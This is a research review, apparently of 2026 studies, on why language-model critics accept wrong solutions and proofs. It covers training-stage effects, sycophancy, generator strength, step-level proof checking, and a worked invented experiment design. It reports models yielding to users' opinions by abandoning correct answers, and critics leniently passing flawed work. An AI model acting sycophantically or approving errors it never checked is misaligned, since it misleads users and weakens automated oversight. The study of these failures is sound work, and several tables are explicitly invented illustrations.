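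### Base models and unstable answers

The studies disagree about base models partly because an answer can change for several reasons. Yao and colleagues separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a suggestion moves it. If x is the suggested answer, firmness is the log-odds of the model's own answer against x before the suggestion, and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces those log-odds. The model can switch to x only if

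push ≥ firmness.

Across 13 checkpoints, post-training made the typical model's lead for its first choice over its second 2 to 20 times as large. A post-trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model, even if the same suggestion shifts both models' preferences equally. Comparing only answers for which the two models have equal leads removes this difference.

With that control, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Base models already moved towards an answer suggested alongside the question, and they moved more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user merely objected to their earlier answer, the base models mostly kept it. All the post-trained checkpoints gave up their answers more often than their base models did, and this increase was already present after SFT.

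Huang and Cai found that models yielded to objections more before post-training than after. They tested 741 checkpoints of 30 models on judgments about moral stories, and wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same one. Because a verdict might change even without an objection, they compared the effect of an objection with that of a neutral remark, such as one saying that the user had been looking at the question again. This control matters in base models. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. Without such a control, much of a base model's apparent sycophancy could be instability, including much of OLMo 3's 78.4% score on SycEval before SFT.

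An opposing opinion raised OLMo-3 7B's rate of switching above that baseline by 24 points at first, and by 59 points once its pretraining included instruction examples. In Apertus 8B, the main increase came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), from 10 to 27 points. Between the base and released versions, yielding to the opposing opinion increased in some models and decreased in others, typically by 11 points.

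Models with similar averages could differ greatly in which stories they yielded on. For models with an SFT stage, the DPO checkpoint predicted most of the released model's pattern, while the base predicted very little of it. Two checkpoints of a critic might likewise each accept 30% of wrong solutions, but different ones. Experimenters should count the solutions that only the earlier checkpoint accepted and those that only the later one accepted, since these changes show what kinds of error training affected.

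### A user's opinion and a stranger's solution

None of these results show that preference training makes critics accept wrong solutions. A model that yields to the user will falsely reject a correct solution if the user says it is wrong. In most of these experiments, the model yielded by rejecting a correct answer that it had written or that was presented as its own.

Of these studies' results, the one about suggestions in the prompt is the closest to the situation of a critic in an automated pipeline, which reads a proposed answer but has no earlier answer of its own to defend and no user's opinion to agree with. In Yao's experiment, merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") moved models at least half as far towards it as a professor's endorsement did. The base models showed this effect, so preference training can't be its only cause. A critic may be similarly biased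 towards any answer it reads.

An experimenter can connect the two behaviours by adding an opinion to the request. These invented figures show how often a critic accepts the same wrong solutions at two checkpoints:

| User's message | After SFT | After DPO, if training adds only yielding | After DPO, if training adds only leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| "I think this is right" | 45% | 65% | 60% |
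| "I think this is wrong" | 35% | 15% | 50% |

Yielding widens the gap between the false acceptance rates under the two opinions but does not change the rate in the neutral condition, whereas leniency raises all three rates. If a critic shows the first pattern, training against sycophancy would do little for an automated pipeline in which nobody states an opinion. Running the same test on correct solutions would show whether the opinions also affect sensitivity.

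Comparing the two opinions with each other is safest, because the neutral condition can distort the result. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Changing the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" to "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average. The equivalent change from the neutral question "Should I go with Luna?" lowered it by 17.0 points. Models said yes to the second neutral question much more often (71% against 48%), so agreement had more room to fall. If preference training changes a critic's neutral acceptance rate, it can change the apparent effect of an opinion in the same way.

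Parikh also tested the stages of four open training pipelines. In all four, telling the model "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement more at the final stage than in the base model. The effect grew most sharply at DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B, from 19 to 42 points. The questions were matters of taste with no wrong answer, so the result supports the claim that models yield more after training, but it doesn't show that they would approve a bad proof.

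### Preference training also changes the solutions

If preference training makes the generator's mistakes more convincing, it could raise false acceptance without changing the critic. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, kept three critics fixed (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and had them judge solutions from each training stage of two generators, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B.

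Each critic first judged the final answer alone, with a short space for reasoning. It then judged the answer together with the generator's explanation, this time without reasoning. Zhu and colleagues divided the wrong answers into those that the critic had accepted at first and those that it had rejected. For Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the share that the critics correctly rejected after reading the explanation was:

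| Wrong answers that the critic, seeing the answer alone, had | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70.3% | 71.7% | 60.2% | 65.6% |
| Rejected | 89.7% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 83.0% |

The drop from 71.7% to 60.2% is the largest in the study; the effect is consistent but usually much smaller. Across both generators and four sets of questions, success on initially accepted answers fell in six of eight cases between SFT and DPO, by 3.8 points on average. Success on initially rejected answers fell in all eight, by 4.0 points on average.

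Most of the increase in false acceptance looks like a change in the critics' threshold. On GSM8K, the critics also accepted more of Tulu's correct answers after DPO. When the two groups of wrong answers are weighted equally, and likewise the two groups of correct answers, sensitivity (d′) fell only from about 2.2 to 2.1, while the threshold (c) moved from −0.27 to −0.47. The explanations made both correct and wrong answers more acceptable to the critics.

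Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the writing more fluent and so removed cues that something was wrong. But the generator's accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 66% to 82% after DPO. The mistakes that disappeared may have been the obvious ones, leaving ones that are harder to detect. Sorting the answers by the critic's first verdict only roughly controls for this.

The rewriting experiments give the fluency explanation weak support. On GSM8K, making explanations more formal and precise made the critics slightly worse for all three generators tested, but simplifying the explanations hurt the critics more. On MATH-500, the formal rewrite helped the critics for two generators and made almost no difference for the third.

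A better test would have the DPO checkpoint rewrite the SFT checkpoint's wrong solutions while keeping every error. If critics accept the rewritten solutions more often than the originals, the writing is the cause. If they accept the DPO checkpoint's own wrong solutions more often but not the rewritten ones, its errors are probably harder to find.

### Crossing the two stages

To separate the effect on the generator from the effect on the critic, an experimenter needs both checkpoints in both roles. Suppose these are the false acceptance rates:

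| Generator | SFT critic | DPO critic |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 30% | 34% |
| DPO checkpoint | 40% | 52% |

A developer who replaces the SFT model with the DPO model in both roles sees false acceptance rise from 30% to 52%. To divide those 22 points, write F(g, k) for the rate when generator g's wrong solutions go to critic k, with S for SFT and D for DPO:

- critic effect = ½ {[F(S, D) − F(S, S)] + [F(D, D) − F(D, S)]} = ½ (4 + 12) = 8 points
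- generator effect = ½ {[F(D, S) − F(S, S)] + [F(D, D) − F(S, D)]} = ½ (10 + 18) = 14 points

The two effects add up to the full 22 points. In this example, most of the rise comes from the solutions, so changing only the critic's training would address only the smaller part of it.

The averaging matters because a model may be lenient towards its own work. Suppose that it accepts its own errors s points more often than another checkpoint's. This raises F(S, S) and F(D, D), where critic and generator are the same model. A comparison along the first row alone would then understate the critic effect by s, and one along the second row would overstate it by s. The average cancels the error. The leniency itself shows up in the interaction:

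interaction = F(D, D) − F(D, S) − F(S, D) + F(S, S) = 2s.

Here the interaction is 52 − 40 − 34 + 30 = 8 points, which would mean s = 4. Preference training could also produce an interaction if the critic learns to favour exactly the features that the generator learns to produce. Adding a generator from another family would help to distinguish this explanation from self-recognition. If the DPO critic is more lenient than the SFT critic even towards that generator's solutions, the change can't depend on the critic recognising its own work.

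The experiment should use problems that both checkpoints get wrong, preferably with the same wrong answer, so that the DPO checkpoint's solutions don't come from a harder set of problems. It also needs correct solutions from both checkpoints. The calculation works better on the z scale when some rates are close to 0 or 100%.

Zhu and colleagues varied the generator's training stage but kept the critics fixed, so they measured only the generator's effect. Lu and colleagues come closer to separating the generator's effect from the critic's because they used base and post-trained models in both roles. Their data should include all four combinations for the Qwen models, but their main results average over the generators. Even separate results for each combination would compare base models with released models, so they wouldn't isolate preference training. That requires the SFT and DPO checkpoints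 of a pipeline such as OLMo 3 or Tülu 3, and ideally a second DPO run from the same SFT checkpoint with the preference labels reversed. If reversing the labels also reverses the sign of the critic effect, the effect depends on what the preferences reward, not just on the extra training.

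## Scaling the critic's capability

A critic may accept a wrong proof because it cannot tell that the flawed step is wrong. It may also accept the proof without examining that step, or notice the flaw and decide to let it pass. The chance that a critic rejects a wrong solution for the right reason is therefore a product of three chances:

P(examines the flawed step) × P(recognises the flaw, once examined) × P(rejects, once recognised)

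These three invented critics reject wrong solutions equally often:

| Critic | Examines | Recognises | Rejects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 40% | 90% | 100% | 36% |
| Unable | 90% | 40% | 100% | 36% |
| Lenient | 90% | 90% | 44% | 36% |

A more capable model should help when a critic accepts an error because it can't recognize it, and a better checking procedure should help when the critic doesn't examine the part that contains the error. Neither would do much for a lenient critic. Even a careful critic may leave steps unchecked, since a proof with a hundred steps may contain more than it can examine in one reading.

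### What four tests predict

An experimenter can give the same solutions to a larger critic, split the problems by whether the critic can solve them alone, give the critic a reference solution or the flaw's location, or ask it about one specific claim. The entries below describe the false acceptance rate, except in the last row.

| Test | Unable | Doesn't look | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same solutions | Falls, with no rise in false rejection | Falls only if the larger critic searches more thoroughly | No consistent change |
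| Problems split by whether the critic solves them | High mainly on those it can't solve | High on both kinds | High on both kinds |
| Reference solution supplied | Falls | Falls if the critic compares the two texts | Little change |
| Flaw's location supplied | Little change | Falls sharply | Little change |
| One claim to check | Refutes false claims hardly more often than true ones | Refutes most false claims and few true ones | Refutes the false claim but still accepts the solution |

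The last column describes a critic that accepts even obviously flawed solutions. A critic that rejects only on strong evidence would also respond to a reference solution, so telling it the true share of wrong solutions is a better test of that kind of leniency.

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in both training and size, so experimenters should compare d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) along with false acceptance rates. In the grid of 37 models, for example, larger critics were more accurate overall but often accepted more wrong solutions.

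A critic can reach the right final answer and still be unable to spot a gap in a proof, which matters when the experimenter splits problems. Pointing the critic to a step suggests that something is wrong with it, so the experimenter also has to point to steps in correct solutions. For the same reason, a test of specific claims needs true claims as well as false ones.

### Fifteen models in both roles

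In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters solved problems and judged each other's solutions. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The paper measures a model's capability by its share of correct attempts, and a problem's easiness by the average share of correct attempts at that problem across all 15 models. Every critic judged eight solutions per problem from every generator, half of them correct where possible.

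False acceptance depended heavily on which model generated the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the strong generator's errors did not come from a harder set of problems. The critic and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, which might explain part of the difference, but nearly all the critics showed the same trend. Faulty answer keys are also unlikely to explain the difference. They could account for all of it only if about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors were actually correct.

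The paper's explanation is that weak generators make errors that are easy to spot. In one example, two people each choose one of the first six primes, and the question is how likely the two numbers are to have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this solution. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic errors and missing answers, and found fewer of these in solutions from stronger generators.

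Taşaltı's audit suggested that some critics mainly check for consistency, which would produce this pattern. The 83% may therefore mean that Qwen2.5-72B stopped checking once the argument seemed coherent, not that it was unable to find the errors.

### Why capability matters most on medium problems

Across all problems, critics that solved more also had higher balanced accuracy. The correlation was strongest, above 0.9, on medium problems, which the 15 models solved 40–50% of the time on average. On hard problems, with average solve rates of 10–30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and stayed flat in the other two areas. On easy problems, with solve rates of 80–90%, balanced accuracy rose steeply once a critic could solve about 90% of them.

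The paper attributes the plateau on hard problems to a minimum level of capability that none of the critics reached. One comparison doesn't fit this explanation well. On mathematics problems with an average solve rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as critics. If failure to solve the problems were the main obstacle, the better solver should have been at least somewhat more accurate as a critic.

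Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as critics differed by about 10 points. The weaker critic must have missed errors, or rejected correct solutions, on problems that it could solve itself.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether false acceptance or false rejection improved. Critics rejected fewer correct solutions as problems became easier, but false acceptance showed no consistent trend with difficulty. That seems odd if critics accept errors because the problems are too hard for them. The paper found that critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A critic that gets a hard problem wrong will then reject a correct solution, but it will also reject a wrong one unless the two wrong answers match. In the hard group, 39.1% of false rejections contained a mistake in the critic's own solution.

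On multiple-choice questions, a critic can do worse than guessing. If there are three options and the critic always chooses a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the wrong ones by chance, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. The paper uses this to explain why critics scored below 50% on its hardest reasoning problems. This is another reason to prefer free-response problems.

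Unlike the ordinary critics, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, which wrote long reasoning before their verdicts, caught more errors as problems became easier. This is what one would expect if capability limited them. Ordinary critics may have missed many errors on easy problems because they didn't examine the solutions closely enough. But even the thinking critics caught fewer errors when the generator was strong.

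### How two improvements can cancel out

When a developer upgrades the generator and the critic together, harder errors can hide the critic's improvement. Suppose these are the false acceptance rates:

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Weak critic | 40% | 80% |
| Strong critic | 20% | 60% |

The strong critic's false acceptance rate is 20 percentage points lower than the weak critic's on solutions from either generator. But a developer who replaces both weak models with strong ones will see false acceptance rise from 40% to 60%, and may conclude that the new critic is worse. The improvement is visible only when both critics judge the same solutions.

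Using a better critic may also help less when the generator is strong. *Variation in Verification* compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the gap in how many errors they caught narrowed as generators improved. On reasoning problems, GPT-4o caught fewer of the strongest generator's errors than Qwen2.5-7B, and each caught fewer than half. GPT-4o kept a slight lead in balanced accuracy only because it accepted more of the correct solutions.

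### Checking olympiad proofs step by step

In Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, critics judge every step of difficult proofs. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, 58% of which were correct.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that weak critics can't identify mistakes. They report the ordinary and harmonic means of the critic's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps. Both accuracies can be calculated from these means, but not which is which. The table lists the higher one as the accuracy on correct steps, an assumption consistent with the paper's finding that critics are too generous.

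| Critic | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 2.38 | −0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 1.98 | −0.20 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% | 1.90 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 1.80 | −1.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 1.03 | −1.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 2% | 0.88 | −1.71 |

Critics accept wrong steps only partly because they can't distinguish them from correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more than twice as many wrong steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its sensitivity (its ability to tell wrong steps from correct ones) was only slightly lower. With Gemini's threshold for accepting a step, it would have accepted about 24% of the wrong steps and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Llama leaned strongly towards accepting but also had much lower sensitivity, so with Gemini's threshold it would still have accepted about 40% of the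 wrong steps, while rejecting 26% of the correct ones.

The marking scheme makes some of these critics look more lenient than they are. The mathematicians marked a step wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself was sound. A critic that misses one error early in a proof may therefore be counted as wrongly accepting many later steps. Scoring whether it finds the first error would avoid this.

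Switching gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort raised the harmonic mean from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts did not meaningfully improve the smaller gpt-oss-20B. The larger model's extra reasoning may have uncovered errors that it missed at low effort. But the harmonic mean also rises when a lenient critic simply becomes stricter, so the gain doesn't distinguish better error detection from a change in threshold.

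Pandit and colleagues also compared how often models write correct steps with how often they judge their own steps correctly. They found that the second figure was usually higher and took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a model that accepts all its own steps is right about only the correct ones, which makes the two figures equal. A higher second figure shows only that the model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

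### When a reference solution raises the grade

If a critic can't solve a problem, a reference solution should help it. Ospanov and colleagues tested this with 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Fourteen models graded each solution from 0 to 7, either with no help or with a correct solution and a marking scheme. The researchers measured agreement with human grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and larger disagreements lowered the score more.

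The help raised agreement by only 0.06 on average. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without it, apparently because they often couldn't follow the reference solution. Even with help, no model's agreement reached 0.70, while agreement between two experts was 0.76. Of four models examined more closely, three still graded too generously when given the reference. Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

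Giving a critic a reference and marking scheme can even make it more lenient. On a larger, machine-made set of flawed proofs, Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode off gave 0.6 points too many without this help and 3.2 too many with it. Qwen3.5-27B went from 3.4 points too few to 1.5 too many, although its agreement with the intended grades improved.

A likely explanation is that each flawed proof is the reference solution with errors planted in it, so a critic that compares the two loosely will find them similar and be inclined to accept the proof. An experimenter could avoid this by supplying a reference that proves the result in a different way. The marking scheme should also be a separate condition, since it may by itself affect how lenient the critic is.

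### Asking the critic to check one claim

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested more directly whether a critic fails to look for the error or cannot find it. Their critics judged whether C or C++ functions contained a security flaw. Each function came with notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some vulnerable functions had false notes that a missing safety check was present, such as a note that line 12 checked for negative values when that line only returned an error code. Some repaired functions had false notes that an existing check was missing.

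The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, the share of repaired functions that it correctly judged safe instead rose from 67% to 79%. The model usually looked at the line in question and found the check that was supposedly missing. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%.

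Liu and Gao then asked the same model to check each note against the code, without judging the whole function:

| Note | Share refuted |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| True assurance | 2% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True alarm | 45% |

When asked to check the assurances, the model refuted 76% of the false ones, so much of its failure in the original task came from not checking. It refuted only 2% of the true ones, which rules out the possibility that the request just made it suspicious of every assurance. The model refuted false assurances and false alarms at nearly equal rates, but it was much worse at telling true alarms from false ones because it also rejected many true alarms. If "refuted" counts as rejecting a note, d′ is about 2.8 for assurances and 0.9 for alarms.

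Liu and Gao caution that alarms and assurances differ in how hard they are to refute. Refuting an alarm requires finding a check that exists, while refuting an assurance requires showing that no check exists. Across 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the model refuted every false assurance for 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm for 48 of the repaired ones. Inability may therefore explain some of the missed flaws. The test covered only one model, and the false assurances cited specific lines that contradicted them. Subtler false assurances would probably be harder to refute.

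In a later test of seven new models, false assurances also significantly lowered detection in four, by 13 to 19 points, while false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any.

A separate check is a more reliable remedy than telling a critic to be careful. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose the wording. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They then checked every note in a separate call and showed the model which ones the code contradicted, which raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% on 300 unseen pairs. Detection improved once the model was shown the contradictions, so it hadn't simply been accepting flaws it had already detected. For another model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

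### Searching for errors before judging them

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, applied a similar separation to whole proofs. Their critic first proposes possible errors in the full solution, then in smaller parts of it. In separate calls, it then judges 16 times whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging proposed errors than at judging whole solutions, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.68. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. But the two scores are for different items, and some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss because they are far-fetched. That would raise the first score without showing that the critic can find subtle flaws.

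The verdicts on whole proofs are better evidence. Nie and colleagues compared their procedure with 16 votes on the complete solution, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of correct solutions:

| Solutions | False acceptance, 16 votes on the whole | False acceptance, errors proposed and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level proofs | 64% | 42% |
| Hard2Verify | 31% | 15% |
| Putnam competition | 62% | 30% |

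A general shift towards strictness can't explain the improvement, because of the limit on false rejection. Extra computation can't explain it either, at least on the research-level proofs, where the procedure also did better with an equal token budget. The same model had proposed the errors, so it could evidently find and recognise many flaws that it missed when judging the whole proof at once. The Putnam result is less convincing because people wrote the correct solutions and models wrote the wrong ones, so style may have helped the critic tell them apart.

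### How far the pattern holds in 2026

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on competition proofs that human experts had graded. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher, while false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. These results agree with the older finding that weaker critics accept more errors, and most of the gap looks like a difference in sensitivity.

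Even so, much of that sensitivity depended on how the critic checked proofs. Naik and colleagues read the smaller models' mistakes and found that the critic often repeated a flawed inference as though it were valid, or invented a missing argument and then accepted the proof. They had Claude Code, a programming agent, search for prompts that would prevent this, and it produced 12. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of these prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to identify the known error, though the best single prompt did so for only 108. One prompt told the critic to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial, so the critic's tendency to fill gaps helped it detect them.

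The figure of 137 overstates how well GPT-OSS-120B would work as a critic in practice. The agent developed the prompts on those same 140 proofs, and a critic that rejects a proof whenever any of 12 strict prompts turns up a problem would reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of 12 calls and accepted a proof only if at least eight approved it. On one of the three test sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Across the open models, the method lowered both false acceptance and false rejection, which changing the threshold alone could not do.

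Missing steps also caused most of the errors that *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found in a cheaper critic. This critic and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 17 solutions, and a manual check found GPT-5.4 right on 13 of them. In 10 of those 13, the cheaper critic had accepted a solution that left out an important step. The check covered only disagreements, so it couldn't reveal omissions that both models overlooked.

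Newer models still miss errors in research mathematics. Nie and colleagues reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints with a procedure that uses frontier models. The procedure found real mistakes in all of them, though the main results survived correction. It also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers had missed this mistake, and so had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review.

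These are individual cases, so they don't give a false acceptance rate for current models. They also don't show whether the AI models that reviewed the work earlier failed to examine the faulty passage or examined it and found nothing wrong. An experimenter could find out by showing the same models that passage alongside similar correct ones and asking whether each is correct.

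## One combined experiment worked through with numbers

A single study can test all five explanations on the same solutions and show whether two causes strengthen each other. The study below is invented, and so are all its numbers except those credited to a source.

The experiment uses two open training pipelines, A and B. The four critics are the SFT and DPO checkpoints of each pipeline. The generators are two other models, one from each family, so no critic judges its own work. For each of 400 problems with a free-response answer, each generator supplies one wrong solution and one correct one. The errors are natural, so that the study can detect shared mistakes. A natural error has no exact correct counterpart, and the closest match is a correct solution to the same problem by the same generator.

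| Factor | Levels | Where it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | SFT, DPO | Between critics, which all judge the same texts |
| Presentation | Plain, polished | Within each solution |
| Author label | None, "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" | Within each solution |
| Family pairing | Generator and critic related or unrelated | Between critics: every solution is a relative's work for two critics and a stranger's for the other two |
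| Whether the critic can solve the problem | Measured in 20 attempts | Between problems and between critics |

Presentation has to vary within each solution. An analysis that treats a terse and a wordy version of the same solution as unrelated answers can't separate the effect of wordiness from a difference in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found this ambiguity in all 24 sets of answers it examined, and linking the two versions of each answer removed it every time.

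The experimenter can measure the last factor but can't assign it. Both checkpoints of a pipeline get the SFT checkpoint's score, because preference training may change which problems a model solves. Adjusting for the DPO checkpoint's own score would hide any false acceptance that resulted from this change.

Every prompt truthfully says that half of the solutions are wrong and that accepting a wrong solution is as serious as rejecting a correct one, so that accepting is not a sensible default. For half of the problems, the question is whether the solution is correct, and for the other half, whether it contains an error.

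### Cutting the grid

A fuller version would use four training stages (base, SFT, DPO and final), all six presentations from the pen problem and all three label conditions. Each problem would need 8 critics × 4 solutions × 6 presentations × 3 labels = 576 verdicts, or 230,400 for the whole study.

The verdicts are fairly cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts for five 2026 language models. At those prices the full grid would cost between about $70 and $1,700, though long solutions would cost more. Open checkpoints need rented hardware instead, but all the model runs for *From Leniency to Suspicion* took only about 30 GPU-hours. The expensive part is people's time, because someone has to confirm that each rewrite still contains its error. At three minutes each, 9,600 texts would take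 480 hours.

The smaller version keeps two training stages and two presentations, and applies authorship labels only to plain text. Each solution appears in four conditions: plain, polished, plain and labelled as the critic's own, and plain and labelled as another model's. This requires 64 verdicts per problem, or 25,600 in total, and 3,200 texts to check.

These cuts limit what the study can test. Without the base and final checkpoints, it can't show what supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on checkable answers does to a critic. With only one kind of polish, it can't separate the effect of tone from the effects of length or claims of having checked. It would also miss a critic that is more likely to accept polished text when it identifies the text as its own.

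Another way to shrink the experiment is a fractional factorial design, which runs a carefully chosen part of the grid. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, a protocol for a health trial, cut 32 combinations of five factors to 16 in this way. Halving the grid makes each two-way interaction indistinguishable from a three-way one. That was acceptable in the trial because its theory predicted no sizeable three-way interactions. It is less acceptable here because whether a solution is correct is also a factor. If training and polish together reduce a critic's sensitivity, that is a three-way interaction between training, polish and correctness, and in a half-size grid it would look the same as an interaction between label and family.

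### How many wrong solutions

Suppose the study should be able to detect a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 40%. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. With different solutions in the two conditions, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353.

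The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of a yes-or-no verdict at the two rates. MRC CBU's published table, *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, uses a slightly different approximation and gives 358, so about 355 is a reasonable figure to plan with. Smaller effects need much larger samples. Telling 30% from 35%, for example, takes about 1,375 per condition.

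Interactions are even harder to detect. Suppose preference training raises false acceptance by 5 points on plain text and by 15 points on polished text. The average effect is 10 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two increases, is also 10 points. But the interaction compares four groups, each with a quarter of the solutions, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. Detecting it takes four times as many wrong solutions in total, about 2,840 instead of 710.

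Detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect takes 16 times the total sample size needed for the average effect, as the statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. A study with 80% power for the average effect has only about 10% power for an interaction that small. If the interaction estimate is significant in such a study, it will on average be more than three times too large.

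### Repeated runs and paired verdicts

Running a critic ten times on 36 wrong solutions gives 360 verdicts, but it doesn't satisfy the requirement of 355 solutions. If verdicts on the same solution have a correlation of ρ, then m runs per solution inflate the variance, compared with independent verdicts, by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten runs and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so the 360 verdicts carry about as much information as 44 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of its programming tasks 13 times and reports design effects of 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. The 13 runs of a task therefore carried as much information as between one and about five independent tasks.

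Critics usually give the same verdict when they receive the same prompt again. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested did so at least 91% of the time. In the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, three identical runs disagreed in about 1% of cases for the two Claude models and 17% for MiniMax.

More runs reduce the noise within each solution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, in which going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6, and reducing it further would require more questions.

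Pairing reduces the required sample much more. Suppose that polishing changes 15% of the verdicts on wrong solutions from "reject" to "accept" and 5% from "accept" to "reject". False acceptance still rises by 10 percentage points, but the other 80% of solutions, whose verdicts stay the same, add no noise. McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of change, then needs about 155 wrong solutions, each judged in both versions, instead of 710 different ones. The free program G*Power can calculate this, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* gives instructions.

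All four critics judge the same texts, so the comparison of training stages is paired too. If a fifth of verdicts change between conditions, 400 problems are enough to detect an effect of about 6 points from training or polish, and an interaction of about 9 points between them. These figures use the conservative assumption that the two wrong solutions to a problem count as one. The comparison between problems that a critic can and can't solve is unpaired. If a critic solves 160 of the 400, that comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

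### The regression

One regression can estimate all the effects together. For the wrong solutions, it is

logit P(accept) = β₀ + critic family + generator + β_T·T + β_P·P + β_TP·T·P + β_O·O + β_A·A + β_F·F + β_S·S + β_M·M + u + v + w·T

The logit of a probability p is ln[p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The general tendency to accept wrong solutions |
| Critic family, generator | One family may be more lenient, and one generator's errors may be harder to catch |
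| β_T·T | Effect of preference training; T is −½ for SFT and +½ for DPO |
| β_P·P | Effect of polish; P is −½ for plain text and +½ for polished |
| β_TP·T·P | How much more polish matters after preference training |
| β_O·O, β_A·A | Effects of the labels "you wrote this" (O = 1) and "another model wrote this" (A = 1), each compared with no label |
| β_F·F | Effect of family pairing; F is +½ if critic and generator are related and −½ if not |
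| β_S·S | Effect of being able to solve the problem; S is the share of the critic's own attempts that were right |
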